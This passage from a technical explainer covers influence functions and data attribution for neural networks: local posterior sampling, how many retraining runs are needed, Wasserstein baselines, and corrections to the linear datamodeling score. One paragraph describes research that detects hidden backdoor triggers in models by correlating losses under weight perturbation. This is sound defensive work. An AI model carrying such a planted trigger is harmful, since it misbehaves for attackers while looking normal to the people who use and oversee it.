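| Mean output | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Variance of the output | 16 | 25.6 | 24.1 |

The predictions are inexact because they assume that the shares change at a constant rate as the example is removed, but they are far more accurate than predicting no change.

Bayesian and classical influence functions nearly agree when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centered on 3 with a variance of 1/6. The covariance between the loss on the 6 and the weight is −1, so the predicted mean without the 6 is 3 − 1 = 2.0, as before.

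### Sampling near one solution

The covariances are right only if the samples come from the whole posterior, including every group of solutions in the correct proportions. Nobody can do this for a large network in a reasonable time, so Kreer and colleagues sample near the weights of one trained model. They start at those weights and repeat a training step that combines a gradient step on a random batch, a pull back towards the starting point, and some random noise. They record the loss on every training example and test input at each sampled set of weights, then calculate the covariances from these losses.

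Bayesian influence functions work for any network with gradients, including the attention layers of language models, which EK-FAC can't handle directly. Which method is faster depends on the task. Kreer and colleagues found EK-FAC about five times faster for a small image classifier. For the largest language models they tried, Bayesian influence functions were about a hundred times faster at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 test prompts.

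*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the same local sampler to check whether a model is handling an input in the usual way. The method records the loss on that input and on a set of trusted inputs as the sampler varies the weights. A weak correlation between these losses suggests that the model may be relying on something abnormal, such as a hidden trigger that an attacker planted. Staying near the trained weights suits this purpose because the check concerns one existing model.

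For distributional influence, this brings back the limit on shares. The full covariance is the average covariance within each group plus the covariance between the groups' averages. In the example with outputs of 0 and 10, the first term is zero because the output doesn't vary within a group, and the second is 1.6. A sampler that stays in one group measures only the first term. Starting it from many trained models and averaging the results still leaves out the second.

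The strength of the pull also affects the predicted change. With the numbers 1, 2 and 6, a pull as strong as the curvature of the total loss halves the prediction, from −1 to −0.5. In general, the local version is close to an influence function with damping, a common remedy for flat directions that adds extra curvature to the Hessian. Kreer and colleagues say they don't yet have a rigorous way to choose the pull's strength or the sampler's temperature.

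Even a perfect sampler would draw from the posterior, which differs from the distribution over training runs. Every training run on 1, 2 and 6 ends at exactly 3, and every run without the 6 ends at 1.5, so the variance between runs is zero in both cases. The posterior's variance, which comes from having limited data, is 0.17 with the 6 and 0.25 without it.

For neural networks, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the idea that training samples from the posterior "likely false". *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tested this idea on many small networks with the same design, trained on a simple synthetic dataset. The share of training runs that ended in each group of solutions differed from the share an approximate posterior gave that group. The shares nearly matched after a mathematical adjustment, but the researchers chose its strength by how well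 the theory then fitted the trained networks.

A user could try to recover the missing part by training many models and calculating the covariance across them between the example's loss and the measurement. This would be correct if training sampled from the posterior. Otherwise it could mislead, because a run that trained badly may have a high loss on almost every example, and examples that don't affect the measurement would then appear to influence it.

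## How many training runs are needed, and how accurate are the predictions?

Retraining is the only way to check a predicted measurement distribution, but it gives only a sample of the true distribution. If the prediction and the sample disagree, the prediction may be wrong or there may be too few runs.

### Detecting a change in the mean or the variance

Suppose a researcher trains $n$ models on the full dataset and $n$ models without one example, all with independent seeds. If the outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. This is how much the difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only about 5 per cent of the time. A shift of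 $d$ standard deviations equals two standard errors when each group has $n = 8/d^2$ models.

The number of runs needed to detect a change in variance depends on the shape of the distribution. If the measurements follow a bell curve, each estimated variance has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, and the difference between two estimates has a relative standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Detecting a change by a fraction $r$ therefore takes $n = 16/r^2$ runs per dataset.

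| Size of the change | Runs per dataset, shift in the mean (in standard deviations) | Runs per dataset, change in the variance (as a fraction) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

Even these numbers are low, because if the true shift is exactly two standard errors, the estimate falls below two standard errors half the time. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,570 runs per dataset. However, the same full-data runs can be reused for every removed example. If there are very many of them, nearly all the noise comes from the runs without the example, and each example needs 400 of those runs instead of 800.

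The experiments that removed random tenths of the data used 50 runs on each side of the comparison. With that many runs, a shift in the mean must be at least 0.4 standard deviations to reach two standard errors, and a change in variance must be at least 57 per cent. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph shifts the mean by about 0.005 standard deviations, so detecting its effect by the same standard would take 320,000 runs on each side.

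Rare failures make variances much harder to estimate. Suppose 99 runs in 100 give the same result and the other fails badly. If removing an example raises the failure rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the variance rises by about 10 per cent. Detecting that increase takes nearly 80,000 runs per dataset, compared with 1,600 if outcomes were normally distributed.

### A baseline for the Wasserstein distance

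An estimated mean shift is about as likely to be too high as too low, whereas an estimated Wasserstein distance tends to be too high, because it can't be negative and two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. Papp and Sherlock (2022) point out in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* that this bias doesn't shrink to zero as the two distributions become more alike. For example, if one value is drawn from each of two identical distributions, the estimated squared distance averages twice the variance, although the true distance is zero.

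The next table shows the size of the problem for bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Each figure is the root-mean-square of the estimated distance over many repeats.

| Runs per dataset | Identical distributions (true distance 0) | Means 0.1 apart (true distance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

With 50 runs per dataset, an estimate of 0.34 is more than three times the true distance and almost the same as the estimate for an example with no influence.

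A researcher therefore needs a baseline. They can split the full-data runs into two random halves and calculate the distance between them. Each half has to be as large as the lists in the real comparison, since smaller lists differ more by chance. Halves of 25 runs would give a baseline about a third too high for lists of 50. Alternatively, the researcher can pool the runs with and without the example, split them at random into two lists of the original sizes, and calculate the distance again, repeating this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the distances from these random splits, the example probably made a difference.

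Papp and Sherlock subtract the baseline from the estimate. For distributional influence, their method would need two separate sets of full-data runs and one set without the example. It subtracts the squared distance between the two full-data sets from the squared distance between one of them and the set without the example. On average, the result is exactly right if the distributions are identical or differ only by a shift. For bell curves, it is too high if removing the example spreads the runs out and too low if it pulls them together. With 50 runs and an initial standard deviation of 1, doubling the standard deviation gives an average estimate of 1.10 when the true squared distance is 1, and halving it gives 0.20 when the true value is 0.25. *Stochastic Runge-Kutta Accelerates Langevin Monte Carlo and Beyond* (2019) uses a similar correction, which it describes as a heuristic, and finds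 that it becomes more accurate as the distributions get closer. The distributions are usually close when only one example is missing.

### Why predictions need fewer runs

Predicted distributions avoid most of this noise. An attribution method adds a separate shift to each existing run's measurement, so the original and predicted measurements share the same random choices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the two sets of samples as "correlated".

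Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 across runs, and the per-run shifts have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The predicted change in the mean is the average shift. With 50 runs, its standard error is 0.014, compared with 0.2 for two independent sets of 50 runs. The average shift is two standard errors from zero with four runs, while independent sets would need 800 runs each. If the shifts are unrelated to the outcomes, the standard error of the predicted change in variance with 50 runs is 0.028 instead of 0.28. If every run shifts by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance between the paired lists is exactly 0.1 for any number of runs.

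Pairing makes a prediction steady, but a steady prediction can still be wrong. Checking it against new runs also brings the noise back. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the concrete mixes, the predicted distribution was closer than the original to the retrained one, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single removal. With 50 runs in each list, even a perfect prediction would typically have been about 0.3 standard deviations from the retrained list.

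Researchers can also pair the retraining runs by using the same seed for a run with the example and a run without it. This doesn't change the true influence, but it reduces the noise in the estimated mean shift if the paired outcomes are positively correlated. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 800 runs to 80. In a long, unstable training run, where even a tiny change leads to a different model, the correlation would be close to zero and pairing would barely reduce the number of runs needed.

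### The leave-one-out dispute

Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that earlier studies often found almost no correlation between attribution methods' predictions and the results of leave-one-out retraining. They cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, which found influence functions fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. For a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 if training used weight decay and 0.51 otherwise. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the retraining results were noisy.

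Nguyen and colleagues averaged predictions and measured effects over seeds in an experiment on 150 handwritten digits, and found that no method's average predictions correlated with the average effect of leaving an image out. But they used only ten seeds, with five snapshots from the end of each run. With ten independent runs, a shift must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to reach two standard errors. In their significance tests, the true effects had an average p-value of 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs when the starting weights varied, compared with about 0.5 expected from pure chance. The retraining results were so noisy that even a perfect method could have scored badly.

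The methods' estimates of the standard deviation of an influence across runs did agree with those from retraining. But this standard deviation is a different quantity from the change in variance caused by removing an example, so the agreement doesn't show that the methods can predict that change. If the runs disagree a lot on a test image, both the true and predicted influences on it will tend to be noisy, whichever training image is removed.

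Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They trained the concrete network with 500 seeds on all the data, then with another 500 independent seeds after removing each of four training mixes in turn. They recorded the predicted strength of one test mix and used exact unrolled differentiation to predict the effect of each removal. The correlation between predicted and actual measurements was close to zero for individual runs, but for averages it rose with the number of seeds and approached 90 per cent with hundreds of them.

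Averaging over seeds matters because even a perfect prediction of the mean shift can correlate weakly with the outcome of a single run. Suppose the standard deviation of the true mean shifts across examples is a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. In single retraining runs, the shifts then account for about 1 per cent of the variance and the seeds for the rest. A perfect prediction's correlation with the outcome is the square root of the share of variance it explains, so it would be only 0.10. Averaging over 500 seeds divides the seed variance by 500 and raises the correlation to 0.91.

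The explanation is convincing, but the experiment is too small to show how accurate the predictions are in general. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a sample of four points is equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1, so a correlation of 0.9 or more would come up by chance one time in twenty. All 500 seeds involve the same four mixes and one test mix, so more seeds make the four averages more precise but don't add a fifth point.

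The same approach would need far more runs on a larger dataset. If the effects of single CIFAR-10 photographs vary by 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.11 with averages over 500 runs. Reaching 0.9 would take about 170,000 runs for each removed photograph.

Seed noise also can't explain all the earlier failures. In the iris experiment, retraining started from the finished weights and used the whole dataset for every update, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.51 can't have come from a new random start or a random choice of batches. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* attributes the drop to the linear approximation, because the predicted changes in the weights were much further from the real ones without weight decay.

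### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once gives a much stronger signal. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Vary and colleagues, the choice of which half of the photographs to train on typically moved the mean by about 0.54 standard deviations, roughly a hundred times as much as one photograph would.

Park and colleagues built the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on this idea. They draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, and retrain on each. An attribution method gives every training example $j$ a score $\tau_j$, and the sum of the scores in a subset is its predicted output. The LDS for one test input is

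$$\mathrm{LDS} = \mathrm{rank\ correlation}\Big(F(S_i),\ \sum_{j \in S_i} \tau_j\Big),$$

where $F(S_i)$ is the actual output after training on $S_i$, averaged over seeds. Averaging the result over test inputs gives the method's overall score. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate it in practice.

Suppose retraining on four subsets gives mean strengths of 40, 42, 43 and 47 MPa, and the predictions are 41, 44, 43 and 46. The predictions put the second and third subsets in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

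Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe that this is already a test of mean influence. The mean influence of a removal is the mean output with all the data minus the mean output without the removed part. The first mean is the same for every subset, so ranking subsets by mean output reverses the ranking of removals by mean influence. Reversing both the predicted and actual rankings leaves their correlation unchanged.

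A distributional LDS generalises the score to other difference functions, such as the variance increase or the Wasserstein distance. It is the correlation between two rankings of the same removals, one computed from the retrained models and the other from the predictions.

### Scoring more than the mean

For their benchmark, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data 20 times and retrained with 50 seeds after each removal. These were the same removals as for the rankings from actual retraining. They applied every attribution method to 50 models trained on all the data.

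On mean LDS, influence functions scored about the same with the full Hessian as with a block-diagonal one, which keeps the curvature within each layer's weights or biases but ignores interactions between these blocks. Wasserstein LDS distinguished the two versions. On variance LDS, unrolled differentiation was the only method that captured changes in variance in the settings tested.

The variance result fits how the methods work, since unrolled differentiation uses a run's whole history while influence functions use only its end. Noise in the retrained variances can't fully explain the result, because every method was scored against the same retraining results and one still did well. But noise limits how high any score can be. If the true variances differed by 10 per cent, perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with estimates from 50 runs. The benchmark also covers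 only small networks, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it preliminary.

The Wasserstein result is harder to interpret, because two methods can differ in Wasserstein LDS even if they predict spread and shape equally well. The Wasserstein distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Suppose four removals shift every run by −2, −1, 0 and 3, and a method predicts 1, 2, 3 and 6, each 3 too high. Mean LDS is a perfect 1, because the order is right. Wasserstein LDS is only 0.2, because it compares the ranking of the true sizes (2, 1, 0 and 3) with the ranking of the predicted sizes (1, 2, 3 and 6). The full Hessian may therefore have done better because its average shifts were closer to the truth. Ranking the removals by the absolute value of their mean influence would test this.

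Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend Wasserstein LDS as the default for benchmarks, partly because it adds almost no computation once the models are trained. That holds with 50 seeds per subset, but many LDS experiments follow Park and colleagues and use about five. With five runs, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 70 per cent, and two identical distributions appear to be about 0.85 standard deviations apart. Benchmarks that now use five seeds would need many more before the new scores were informative.

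### Predictions of the wrong size

Mean LDS also can't detect the scale errors of EK-FAC and similar approximations, because multiplying every predicted mean shift by ten leaves their order unchanged.

A wrong scale can change the other rankings. For example, a measurement might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and two removals might leave its mean unchanged. Removal E moves every run outwards by 5 per cent of its distance from the mean. Removal F moves runs outwards by 2 per cent but adds scatter, so its per-run shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1.

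| Removal | Change in variance, true | Wasserstein distance, true | Change in variance, shifts ten times too large | Wasserstein distance, shifts ten times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.10 | 0.050 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.40 | 0.55 |

E's true influence is twice F's, but the inflated predictions rank F first. The inflation multiplies the part of the change in variance due to the covariance between shifts and outcomes by ten, and the part due to the scatter of the shifts by a hundred.

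To correct the scale, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the gradient $v$ of the loss on a training example with $w$, the result of multiplying $v$ by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse. They choose the factor $\alpha$ that brings $\alpha w$ as close as possible to $v$ over many training examples. Least squares gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum v^{\top} w}{\sum w^{\top} w}.$$

If a single gradient $v = (1, 2)$ comes back as $w = (3, 5)$, then $\alpha$ is 13/34, or about 0.38, and every per-run shift should shrink to 38 per cent of its size. To do this, the factor should multiply the approximate inverse Hessian. But the paper says to multiply the approximate Hessian by it, which would make the shifts larger.

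Rescaling made no difference to the mean LDS of EK-FAC, as expected, and slightly improved its Wasserstein and variance scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that without rescaling, the predicted changes in distribution didn't even look reasonable. Rescaling uses one factor for the whole network, so it can only fix an error that all the layers share. If the shifts from one layer are too large and those from another too small, their proportions stay wrong.

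### Correcting the score for seed noise

An LDS based on a few seeds per subset underestimates an attribution method, for the same reason that single leave-one-out runs do. Vary and colleagues calculate by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance due to the seed divided by the variance of the true means between subsets. Averaging over $R$ seeds divides the noise by $R$, so the averages have a variance of $1 + \lambda/R$ times the signal. Independent noise doesn't change their covariance with the predictions. The measured correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by

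$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

The median ratios in their three experiments give these factors:

| Model | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Language model judging answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Language model trained further on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For the photograph classifier with five seeds, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.385. The formula applies to ordinary correlation. For normally distributed values, the corresponding rank correlations are slightly lower, at 0.483 and 0.370.

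The ratio depends on how much data the experiment removes. If the effects of single photographs add up, removing a random tenth instead of a random half would raise the CIFAR-10 ratio from 3.43 to about 9.5 and lower the factor for five seeds from 0.77 to 0.59. A form of pairing also improved the Wikipedia figure. Every subset in that experiment used the same seeds, so Vary and colleagues could subtract each seed's average effect before they estimated the noise.

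The correction needs at least two seeds per subset. It calculates the variance between seeds within each subset, averages this over the subsets, divides by $R$ and subtracts the result from the variance of the subset averages. In the CIFAR-10 case, if the signal has a variance of 1, the five-seed averages have a variance of 1.686. Subtracting 3.43/5 = 0.686 leaves 1, and the correlation rises from 0.385 back to 0.5.

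The correction changes how best to divide training runs between seeds and subsets. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces noise but leaves fewer subsets for the same number of runs. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best balance between the two, their bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the total number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction gave less bias than 20 seeds without it. Researchers can also use two seeds to reconstruct a score comparable with older five-seed results. This took between 2.1 and 5.2 times fewer retraining runs for the same accuracy.

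Using few subsets causes a separate bias that makes the rank correlation too close to zero on average. For normally distributed values with a true rank correlation of 0.483, the expected estimate is 0.461 with 20 subsets and 0.393 with four. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that Hoeffding published in 1948. In their test of TRAK on CIFAR-10, using 32 subsets with the formula was as accurate as using 96 without it.

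Noise in the attribution method also lowers the score, and averaging predictions over several full-data models reduces this noise in the same way. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the score of a much larger group of models to within 0.008 from as few as two such models.

All these corrections apply to mean influence. They treat the variance between seeds as noise to subtract, while variance-increase influence depends on how that variance differs across subsets. If the variance is 2 for one subset and 4 for another, the correction averages them to 3, which removes the difference that variance-increase influence needs.

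The algorithm calculates a variance for each subset before averaging them, and these variances could be used to compute a variance LDS, but they would also be noisy. With the 40 seeds per subset that Vary and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, each variance has a standard error of about 23 per cent if the outputs are normally distributed. If the true variances differed by 10 per cent, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.40 with the estimates. Researchers could correct for this in the same way, by subtracting the expected sampling noise from the variation among the estimated variances.
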